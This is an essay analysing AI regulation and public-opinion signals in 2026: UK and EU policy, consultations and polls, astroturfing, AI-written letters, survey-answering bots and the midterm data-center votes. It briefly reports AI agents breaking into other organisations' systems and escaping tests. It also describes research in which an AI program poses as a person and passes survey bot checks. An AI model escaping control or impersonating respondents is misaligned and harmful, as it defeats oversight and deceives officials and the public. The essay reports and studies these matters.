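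The emphasis changed after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In August Narayan told Reuters that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing no longer gave enough protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. On 4 September a parliamentary committee wrote to ask him for an update. The letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), began with the OpenAI agents' escape.

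Three days later, Narayan (2026) replied to Parliament as a whole in *Artificial intelligence update*. He said he was responding to rapidly advancing capabilities and a series of recent incidents, one of them reported by the AI Security Institute. He cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The update did not list a frontier AI bill.

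By October Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replying that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan said in the same speech that the British public was "right to expect" the government to take AI's risks seriously. That remark comes closest to giving public opinion as a reason, but it is about what people are entitled to, not how many want a law.

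The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the fullest account of how his view had changed. In November he read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He also said that a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI tools. Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, report that he admitted he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. He credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of the issues. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) adds that he wanted an international agreement by the end of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

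These statements suggest that ministers changed their minds about the danger rather than about what voters thought. But politicians have a reason to present their decisions this way, because acting on expert advice sounds more responsible than following the polls. Burnham's remark about needing to be persuaded is the most convincing, because he admits a mistake. The incidents, the arrival of a new prime minister and Narayan's promotion all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. The government's private polling from that summer, and what ministers said to each other about it, would help to separate them.

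Britain's dependence on American companies may also have made ministers cautious about a law regulating them, even if the public supported one. The AI Security Institute needs developers' permission to test models before release. The Tribune cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Narayan said he had spent weeks working with Washington and the companies to keep the institute's access.

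#### Seventy signatures and a committee

MPs and peers sent ministers other signals in September. On the 8th Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can displace or get around human authorities. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

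The UK government said Sobel's bill was not the right approach. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government was still "exploring" narrower national security measures. Sobel had used a procedure that lets an ordinary MP argue for a new law in a short speech, and few such bills pass without the government's help.

The letter's seventy signatories make up about one in twenty members of the two Houses of Parliament. They include peers, who don't answer to voters, so the letter is evidence of legislative will but only weak evidence of public opinion. Labour MPs who signed were publicly asking their own prime minister to change course, which few would do over something they thought trivial. But one organisation had written the bill and published the letter, so ministers couldn't treat the signatures as seventy independent judgements.

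On 14 September, a week after Narayan's update, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for an AI bill and a single regulator. Sobel also chairs that committee, so its report and his own bill are less independent than they look. But the committee has 12 members, MPs and peers who include Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, and it began its inquiry in July 2025, a year before the OpenAI incident. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions with witnesses. The inquiry was another consultation of people who chose to write or were invited by the committee.

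The committee was mostly asking for something different from what was promised in 2024, so the contrast with the government's update is smaller than it first appears. The committee concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, while the 2024 promise concerned only the developers of the most powerful models. A minister could reject the committee's bill and still introduce a frontier bill, or accept the committee's bill and not introduce a frontier bill.

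In November a later report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came closer to the original promise. It argued that incidents in which AI agents had escaped tests were damaging public trust, and it asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. The committee wanted a regulator that could pause risky training and delay a model's release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee also claimed that people and businesses will be slow to use AI they don't trust, an argument that suits a government that cares about growth.

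### When the replies reject the government's plan

The British government held a large consultation on copyright and AI. It favoured letting companies train AI on protected work unless the owner opted out. Thousands of people replied, and most rejected that option. Elton John, Paul McCartney and Kate Bush were among the artists who publicly opposed it. Although the consultation wasn't about safety, it shows what a government may do when most respondents reject its preferred option.

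The UK government did not carry out its plan or adopt what most respondents wanted. In December 2025, ministers asked participants to keep engaging while the government looked for a solution that would suit both the creative industries and AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*. A further report in March 2026 proposed no compulsory licensing scheme, no levy on AI companies and no new regulator, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *AI View* (2026). The report did propose ending a little-used form of copyright for computer-generated works with no human author.

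Ministers were right not to treat the replies as a referendum, because writers and musicians had their income at stake and were far more likely to respond than people who simply use AI. But ministers did learn from the replies how much the subject mattered to a large, organised group with famous members. A national poll would have been a poor way to learn this, because creators are a small part of any random sample. Ministers could not ignore this group or easily satisfy it, so further delay was predictable.

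In a consultation on frontier safety, developers, their trade associations and campaign groups would probably supply more of the detailed replies than they did on copyright, because most people don't stand to lose income if a developer skips a safety test. Ministers could then hear much less from the public, even if more people cared about the outcome.

### Europe delays its rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. Most of these duties were to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament agreed its position on 25 March 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. The final law moves the start dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay had little direct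 effect on frontier safety because the Act's separate duties on developers of general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025.

Companies had asked for a delay well before the Commission proposed one. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter seeking a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day. Some governments also wanted a pause, and Sweden's prime minister had called for one in June. Member states vote on EU laws, so their positions gave the Commission direct evidence of whether a delay could pass.

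The Commission said it changed its mind because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and several countries hadn't yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. It said that consultations with stakeholders had revealed these problems. Businesses are well placed to report a missing standard, which a survey of ordinary Europeans would hardly have revealed.

But the companies complained about much the same problems in their letter, so it is unclear from the official explanation whether the facts or the complainants persuaded the Commission. The standards were already late in July, when the Commission refused. By November, either the delay to the standards had become worse or more certain, or political pressure had grown. Dated internal assessments of the standards would help show which.

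Without the standards, the EU could have started the duties on time with temporary guidance, leaving companies less certain about how to comply, or delayed them, leaving people unprotected for longer. Europeans' views are relevant to that choice, and at least one government has asked its public about AI rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyses a telephone survey that the German government commissioned in June 2023, with a random sample of 1,506 people. The survey asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the planned EU rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough.

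The study found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political leaning and on whether they thought the EU's rules were adequate. A German minister who consulted only industry would have missed those differences. But the survey took place before the Act was final and included no question about a delay, so it can't show that Germans opposed one.

### Comments on draft rules in China

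Chinese authorities also invite comments on draft rules for AI. In April 2023 the country's internet regulator published a draft on generative AI and gave people a month to respond. The final version that July was looser and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. The comments may have contributed to the changes, but so may private lobbying or other ministries that wanted faster growth. The regulator didn't publish the comments, so outsiders can't tell whose views mattered. Australia's consultation had weak points too, but anyone can compare its 447 published submissions with what the government did.

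### What each method can show

Besides surveys and consultations, some governments have tried deliberative panels. Organisers pick members by lot, adjusting the selection so that the group resembles the population in characteristics such as age and education. The members hear from experts, debate among themselves and write recommendations. Belgium held a panel on AI in early 2024, with 60 residents who met over three weekends.

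| Method | Who takes part | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who chooses to reply | Arguments, practical problems and how strongly organised groups feel | The count on each side says little about the public |
| Representative survey | A sample that a pollster selects | How many people lean each way | Many answer without having thought about the subject |
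| Deliberative panel | A small group chosen by lot | What people conclude after learning and discussion | Organisers choose the experts, and the group is small |

The number of people who take part means something different for a poll, a panel and a consultation. If 60% of a random sample of 1,500 people support a rule, the true figure is probably within about 2.5 points of that. With 60 panel members, the margin would be about 12 points even if everyone invited had accepted. Nobody can calculate a margin for a consultation, because nobody knows how likely each sort of person was to reply. Some of the replies may also be copied or fabricated.

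Panel members also stop resembling the public as they learn. If 45 of 60 members end up supporting a licence for frontier developers, that suggests what informed people might accept, but most voters won't have spent three weekends on the subject. A minister should give more weight to the panel's reasons when judging whether a bill is wise, but should look at a survey to judge whether it will lose votes, preferably one that also measures how much people care about the issue.

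The methods work better in sequence. A government could consult first to learn which ways of testing models are practical, then ask a representative sample to choose among them, with their costs included. A panel could then consider the choices that left survey respondents unsure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a public consultation on exactly which uses of AI a new law should ban. That consultation would help identify legitimate uses that the ban would cover by accident, but it would be a poor measure of how many people want the ban.

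## Which signals are paid for or fabricated, and can their readers tell?

A campaign may have paid for a message, written it, or made up its apparent sender, yet officials who read letters, consultation replies or polls usually assume that each answer came from a person who holds that opinion. *Astroturfing* means presenting organised or paid activity as spontaneous citizen opinion. People also use the word for open campaigning they dislike, so it helps to separate five practices, because officials can learn something different from each.

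| Practice | What happens | What an official can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed advocacy | A group argues under its own name, and its funders are on record | Where the group stands, and how much its funders will spend |
| Advocacy with a hidden sponsor | A group campaigns without saying who pays | That somebody values the outcome enough to pay, and whether the arguments are any good |
| Supplied text | Real people send words that a campaign wrote for them | That these people were willing to send it, though it may have taken them seconds |
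| Invented or impersonated senders | A campaign uses made-up names, or real names without permission | Nothing about the people named |
| Automated survey answers | Software completes a survey while posing as a person | Nothing about the public, and the false answers distort the real ones |

One campaign can combine several of these. In August 2026 a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the state's attorney general was fighting in court. The group's website offered to help people write to him. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, an archival producer describes using the site. She typed 14 words thanking the attorney general for trying to block the merger. The site's AI software drafted a letter in her name that described a struggle to find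 work, which she had never mentioned, and urged him to drop his opposition.

The group's co-founder says the software only helps people tell their real stories, and the site does let them read a letter before sending it. He would not say who pays for the campaign. If she had sent the letter without reading it, the attorney general would have received the opposite of her opinion from a real voter at a real address, and an identity check would not have caught the problem.

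### The fake comments on net neutrality

The best-measured case of fabricated opinion dates from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). For the New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments*, investigators obtained tens of thousands of internal emails and planning documents, along with bank records and invoices, so the finding doesn't depend on guesses about writing style.

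According to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*, a campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, which supported repeal, and one 19-year-old college student produced 7.7 million, which opposed it. Anyone who counted only those 16 million comments would have concluded that the country was split about 52 to 48 in favor of repeal, although a few contractors and one student had produced them all.

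The industry's contractors were lead generators, firms that collect people's details for marketers. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of them agreed to pay $4.4 million, but that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. The legal news site Law&Crime quotes the report as saying that she had not found that the companies or their lobbying firm broke New York law, although their conduct raised "serious concerns". So a sponsor that orders many supportive comments and intends them to be real may still receive forgeries.

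Reviewers could see quite easily that something was wrong. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, a Brookings article by the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner. But duplicates alone don't prove forgery, because real people also send identical form letters. Language models can remove even this clue by writing a different comment for every name.

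The FCC did repeal the rules. But repeal was its own proposal, so it might have done the same if nobody had commented.

### Do legislators notice machine-written letters?

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators could tell letters written by a language model from letters written by people. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes, and GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time, produced new letters based on these examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, choosing at random whether each was written by a student or the model.

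The offices replied to 17.3% of the letters written by students and 15.4% of those written by GPT-3, a relative drop of about one-ninth, according to a Cornell press release by Blackwood (2023), *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*. On gun control and health care, the rates were almost identical. On education, GPT-3's letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could be due to chance. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, their reply rate was about 4 percentage points lower.

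Replies only indirectly measure whether an office believed a letter. Kreps and Kriner reasoned that busy staff would not answer an obviously robotic one. But an office that answers everybody would also answer a letter it suspected, and about five in six of the human-written letters got no reply either. The experiment therefore shows that offices treated the two kinds of letter almost alike, not that they couldn't tell them apart. It also didn't measure whether a letter changed anyone's estimate of public opinion or anyone's vote.

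Cornell students wrote the human letters for the experiment, and a program sent them to legislators around the country. The experiment therefore compared machine-written letters with ghostwritten human ones, both written without knowledge of the legislator's district. Letters from actual constituents might have got more replies than either kind.

Some legislators told the researchers afterwards how they spot fakes. They look for local details, and a few represent districts so small that they can recognise a false name. One grew suspicious of a letter from a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father. Members of Congress have far more constituents, so they would find it harder to recognise names.

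Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with a current model. Newer models make fewer mistakes like the Rebecca Johnson one and can add convincing local details, which should raise the reply rate. But the staff in the experiment opened these emails in 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and staff today may be warier of any polished letter, so the 1.9-point gap could now be smaller or larger.

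### Suspected cases since 2025

The largest recent case involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Southern California. Before its board voted in June 2025 on fees for gas furnaces and water heaters, it received more than 20,000 comments opposing them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. The board normally receives only a handful of comments on an item. It rejected the proposal 7 to 5.

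The headline of Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, goes further than the article's evidence. The reporters could not establish what the AI did or who paid. When the agency contacted a small group of the supposed senders, only five answered. Two confirmed sending a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random draw from all the senders, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Between about 3,000 and 19,000 of the 20,000 comments would then be forged, leaving at least about 1,000 real ones, still far more than the board usually gets.

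Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about costs, and the consultant who ran the campaign said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. The margin was two votes, so any of these could have affected the result.

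In March 2026 California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate the campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). A San Francisco area coalition organised by a business group, the Bay Area Council, had used a similar platform called Speak4 to email another air-quality board. An organised email campaign is not necessarily forged, and that account does not show that the Bay Area senders were unaware of their letters.

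These California cases were unrelated to AI policy, but a case in Coweta, Oklahoma, came closer because it concerned an AI data center. The city received nearly 300 almost identical emails supporting the project. When the vice mayor contacted one supposed sender, the man said that he had not written the email and that he opposed the data center. Another email reportedly carried the name of a council member's dead relative. The developer abandoned the project at the end of March 2026 after strong local opposition.

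The Blaze's *Nothing says fake grassroots like an email from a corpse* (2026), an opinion column hostile to data centers, blames the project's supporters for the Coweta emails. The supporters had an obvious motive, but nobody has established who sent the emails, and a local activist supplied much of the account. The emails concerned land and power, so officials could learn nothing from them about safety rules for frontier models. No comparable forgery seems to have come to light in a debate over frontier safety, but a forger who avoided the names of dead people and of residents whom officials know might well have escaped notice.

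### Could software answer the polls?

If officials trust letters less, they will probably rely more on polls, and most polls are now online. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI program that took surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. When the program was instructed to help Republicans, the share of its simulated voters who chose the party's 2028 presidential candidate rose from 38% to 97%, but the mix of party loyalties they reported stayed the same.

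Westwood then calculated how many such answers would have changed the leader in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential race. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough, in samples averaging about 1,600 people. These numbers are small because the race was nearly tied, and it would take more to change the leading answer on a lopsided question.

Suppose 65% of the real respondents to a poll want more AI regulation. Fake respondents who all answered the other way would have to make up 23% of the sample to bring that below half. If 80% of real respondents agreed, the fake share would have to be above 37%. But on a question that splits people 51% to 49%, as Fox's question on international cooperation did, 2% would be enough. Secret manipulation therefore threatens close questions about details, such as preemption or penalties, much more than the finding that most people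 want some rules.

#### What pollsters replied

Survey researchers objected that a program can pass one questionnaire much more easily than it can go undetected in a panel. Some firms track their panel members for months, checking their devices, their locations and whether their answers stay consistent. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood never tested his program against such monitoring. They also complain that others can't check his results because he withheld his code. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected their reply. One of them works for the survey firm Prolific and another used to advise it.

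Verasight, whose poll found 89% support for independent review of powerful models, also defended its methods. Its *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes how the company requires members to have an American mobile number from a paid carrier, compares their details with public records, and limits how many surveys each person takes. The limit reduces what a cheat can earn, but a political campaign trying to shift a result wouldn't be doing it for the survey payments.

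Two attempts to measure the problem give different answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes one, which Prolific paid for. That study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so they were probably more reliable than an average sample.

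*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is the newer and more convincing study because its data and materials are public, so outsiders can check the results. The study surveyed 211 people in person and 893 respondents on seven online platforms. Only 2.4% of the people tested in person failed any of the five best tests for AI. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that an earlier investigation found apparent bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

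Verasight's failure rate was 8.6% in a sample of 105. Its June poll found 89% support for independent review. If 8.6% of that poll's respondents had been fake, support among the real ones would have been between 88% (if all the fakes supported review) and 97% (if none did). The question's wording and lack of a "not sure" option are therefore much stronger reasons to doubt the 89% than bots are.

Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build programs that could escape detection. The tests caught all six that were built without knowledge of the survey. They never caught a seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practice on them. This seventh program was slow and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so the researchers doubt that anyone would use it to make money. That reasoning does not apply to political manipulation. At that price, the 52 answers in Westwood's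 calculation would cost about $324, although the manipulator would also need 52 believable accounts and advance knowledge of the tests.

#### Choosing respondents at random

Polls are much better protected when the pollster chooses the respondents, because a program can't be used to sign up for them. Westwood thinks polls that draw home addresses or telephone numbers at random are probably immune. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes the same argument for two long-running academic surveys that select people in advance and interview many of them face to face. Someone chosen at random for an online survey could still ask a chatbot to fill it in, but that would corrupt only one response.

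Annenberg's and AP-NORC's polls on AI already have this protection. Their results leaned the same way as those of the opt-in polls, which would be an unlikely coincidence if fake respondents had produced the opt-in results.

### Accusations about money on both sides

Some opponents of AI regulation claim that wealthy donors manufacture public concern about safety, and some supporters claim that industry-funded groups pose as ordinary citizens. Public records can prove that money changed hands, but payment alone does not prove that the concern is manufactured or that the groups misrepresent who they are.

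#### Is safety concern manufactured?

Some of the money behind stricter rules comes from the AI industry. The newsletter HR NEWS (2026), drawing on filings and press reports, says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the effort led by Public First, a political network that supports transparency rules and opposes overriding state laws. Anthropic gave a nonprofit in the network a sum that earlier reporting put at $20 million, on condition that none of it be spent on elections. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rules it already follows might burden its rivals more than Anthropic.

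These gifts show that a company with a commercial interest helps pay for safety advocacy. To show that the public's concern is fabricated, critics would need evidence that people don't hold it or wouldn't hold it without the campaign. Polls by Annenberg, AP-NORC and Fox, which safety groups did not fund, found widespread concern. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, about the same share of voters said AI could endanger humankind in August 2025, before the Public First network existed, as in October 2026, after both networks had spent heavily.

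That comparison doesn't rule out the influence of earlier donations, which may have paid for research and publicity that shaped what people read about AI. But people who got an opinion from a paid campaign still hold that opinion. A legislator who wants to know how her constituents will vote should ask whether they would keep it after hearing the other side. The Program for Public Consultation's survey suggests that people still support rules on some uses of AI after hearing the arguments against them.

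#### Do industry groups pose as citizens?

Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman supported, has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Filings show that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to HR NEWS. Anyone who looks up the filings can therefore see that technology investors pay for much of its advocacy.

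Voters are unlikely to look up who funded an advertisement, and the names in it won't help them much. Leading the Future works through two affiliates, "Think Big" and "American Mission". Public First's affiliates are "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values". None of the four names mentions AI, so a viewer could see an advertisement from either network without realising that a group trying to influence AI policy had paid for it.

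Posing as citizens is a more serious charge than choosing a vague name. To prove it, a critic would have to show that a group claimed members it didn't have, hid its organisers, or used people's names without permission, as someone did in Coweta. Industry funding doesn't prove any of these. Some people do oppose AI regulation, and in Annenberg's surveys 8% of adults, or about 20 million Americans, thought the government had already done too much. An industry group could fill a hearing room with sincere supporters, but their attendance would be very weak evidence of what the other 92% think.

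#### Nonprofits and influencers

Both networks include nonprofits as well as super PACs. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, can run issue ads without naming its donors. HR NEWS says the side that wants stricter rules also has a transparency problem. Anthropic's gift to that side's nonprofit is public knowledge, but that doesn't reveal who else gave.

When a nonprofit keeps its donors secret, a legislator who sees its advertisements can't tell how many people it represents. If it raised $10 million, the money could have come from 100,000 people giving $100 each, which would be evidence that a lot of people care, or from one company, which would be evidence only about that company. She should therefore treat the nonprofit's spending as a sign that at least one donor cares.

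Followers can't tell an influencer's paid opinion from an unpaid one unless the influencer discloses the payment. An identity check won't help, because the influencer is a real person with real followers. To prove that an influencer took money for a post about AI, a critic needs a contract, an invoice or an admission. Similar wording in several posts is poor evidence, because people who agree often repeat each other. Even proof of payment doesn't show whether the influencer believed the message, since a campaign would naturally start by hiring people who already agreed with it.

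### When officials dismiss real opinion

Officials who know that signals can be paid for or fabricated may mistake genuine opinion for manufactured opinion. In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner warn that machine-written letters will give officials strong reasons to doubt real ones. Officials may also find this doubt convenient, because it lets them ignore people who disagree with them.

The air-quality vote shows how this can happen. A Sierra Club official who supported the fees told the Los Angeles Times that the CiviClick campaign "calls into question the validity of the opposition". The campaign does cast doubt on the 20,000 emails, but the residents who came to the meeting to complain about costs and the local governments that objected were real. A board member who ignored all the opposition because some of it looked fake would have misjudged the district as badly as one who took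 every email at face value.

Supporters of data centers often accuse local opponents of serving China, according to a column in The Blaze. In Box Elder County, Utah, a newspaper reviewed emails to the county commissioners and found that only about 2% supported a proposed data center. Two commissioners who had backed the project then lost their Republican primaries. Voters may have had other reasons, but the emails were a better guide to the commissioners' prospects than the theory that outsiders had stirred up the opposition.

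Software that detects machine-written text can make officials' mistakes worse. Kreps and Kriner mention detectors with an accuracy close to 90%. Suppose an office receives 1,000 letters, 100 of them written by a language model, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of each kind. It will flag 90 of the machine-written letters and 90 of the 900 that people wrote, so half of the flagged letters will be human work. A machine-written letter may also express a constituent's real opinion, since a person who struggles with written English has a good reason to ask a chatbot for help.

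### Which defences work against what?

No single defence protects officials from all five practices.

| Defence | What it helps to catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking senders' identities | Invented and impersonated people | Real people sending text they haven't read, and hidden sponsors |
| Disclosing sponsors | Hidden funding | Forgery by a contractor, as in the net-neutrality case |
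| Publishing full questionnaires | Slanted questions and selective headlines | Fake respondents |
| Choosing respondents at random | Software and people that volunteer for surveys | Slanted questions, and answers from people who barely care |

Identity checks suit consultations, where officials can contact people after the deadline. An agency that receives 20,000 comments could write by post to 300 senders picked at random instead of verifying every comment. If half replied, it could estimate the share of genuine comments to within about 8 percentage points, provided that those who replied resembled the rest. Publishing that share beside the total would let officials discount the forgeries without discarding everything else. Requiring proof of identity before anyone can comment would stop more fakes, but it would put off some of the people consultations already fail to reach.

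Protecting privacy can prevent some checks. The city of Coweta redacted the names on the suspicious emails before releasing them, so residents couldn't check whether someone had used theirs. A city could solve this by letting residents ask privately whether it had received a message in their name.

Sponsor disclosure is most useful for letters and advertisements whose senders are real. If a legislator can see that ten groups share one funder, she can count them as one. California has required automated online accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people about politics since 2019, but the law doesn't mention AI. A sponsor disclosure rule would also have to cover the firms that draft and deliver letters, because those firms know who hired them.

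An official reading a poll should look for both a published questionnaire and random sampling. The questionnaire lets readers check for loaded questions, which can produce misleading answers even from a random sample of real voters. Random sampling helps guard against answers generated by software, which are of little use even when the question is fair. When a legislator can't afford a poll of her district, Kriner suggests meeting voters in person. Those who attend will be the ones who feel most strongly, but she will know they are real people and can ask them what they mean.

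## What did the 2026 midterm elections show about AI safety, and how was the result read?

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress. The same day, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and sided with the opponents in 40. Politicians, campaigners and investors soon described the day as a verdict on AI. Legislators take election results more seriously than polls because elections can end their careers, but a ballot doesn't show which complaint decided a voter's choice.

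### One exit poll under several names

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in a CBS exit poll called AI data centers a major factor.

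The NBC, CNN and CBS figures come from the same poll. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the research firm SSRS ran one survey for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and MS NOW. In its methods statement for the previous year's survey, SSRS (2025) says that the networks write the questionnaire together and that each may put its own name on the poll. Matching figures from these networks are therefore not independent confirmation of a result.

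SSRS interviewed about 75,000 voters across all 50 states in the two weeks before the election, and about 25,000 more in person at polling places in 15 states. It drew many of these voters at random from voter lists and others from an opt-in online panel, after checking that the panel members were registered to vote. Chance error is tiny in a sample of that size, but a large sample doesn't correct for an ambiguous question.

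Some published figures from the survey still disagree. NDTV Profit (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, says two-thirds of voters in the NBC poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, reports that 58% of voters in Ohio, 56% in Texas and 55% in Mississippi held that view, according to exit polls. The national figure was probably below two-thirds, unless voters in other states were much more pessimistic.

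### What "a crucial factor" measures

More voters called other issues crucial or major than the 56% who said so of AI and data centers. About nine in ten said it of government corruption, and about as many said it of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). AI and data centers ranked last of the five issues listed, according to HeadTopics' *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, which cites the Washington Post.

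AI fared much worse in polls that made people choose between issues than when voters rated each issue separately. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% named AI and data centers as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and a Gallup poll in which they ranked 10th of 11 issues.

Some voters may also have settled on a reason after choosing a candidate. Someone who picked the Democrat because of prices, and whose candidate spent the autumn attacking data centers, could honestly tell an interviewer that data centers mattered a great deal.

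The question's wording makes the figure even less useful as evidence about frontier safety. Free Press Journal and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) both say the question was about "AI and data centers", a phrase other reports shortened. Voters worried about higher electricity bills, losing their jobs or a model escaping human control would all have given the same answer.

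Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covered AI and data centers separately. Of registered voters, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which ranked it 11th of 16 issues, behind the economy at 84%. The share was 54% among those backing Democratic candidates and 34% among those backing Republicans. On data centers, 61% disliked political leaders who support building them nearby, while 8% liked such leaders.

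Even Pew's question about AI covers children's chatbots and job losses as well as catastrophic risk. To isolate frontier safety, a pollster could ask voters whether a candidate's position on testing the most powerful models affected their vote, and then ask what that position was, since voters who can't say probably didn't base their vote on it.

### The votes on data centers

The ballot measures are better evidence of the direction of opinion, since each concerned one subject and had no party's name beside it. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia, gives the fullest count. Voters passed 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra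 review for certain developments, including data centers.

Other totals differ for several reasons. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) says "at least 33", a tally from election night, when about a dozen results were still missing. The Washington Post's figure of at least 38 counts places rather than measures, and Wilmington, Ohio, alone voted on four measures. Bloomberg's figure of 43 cities is higher than the total number of contests on 3 November. It may include some of the six local votes held earlier in the year, all of which also went against data centers, but the report doesn't explain its figure. Three more votes were due in December.

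Reports also disagree about Ohio, which had 21 of the 41 measures. The Cato Institute says 21 restrictions passed there. Ballotpedia lists 15 restrictions that passed and six measures favoring data centers that voters rejected. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) names five Ohio towns that approved outright bans, but Ballotpedia counts three full bans and lists bans with narrow exceptions separately.

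The overall result stands, but the details of the measures make it look less drastic. Voters approved five full bans on data centers, all local, although The New Republic's headline could leave a reader thinking that ten states had banned them. Three of the other measures were six-month pauses in Maine, and nine of the 40 results were on advisory questions with no legal force. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that several of the new rules apply only to large sites, typically those that use more than 25 megawatts, and that a proposal for a statewide vote in Ohio failed to qualify.

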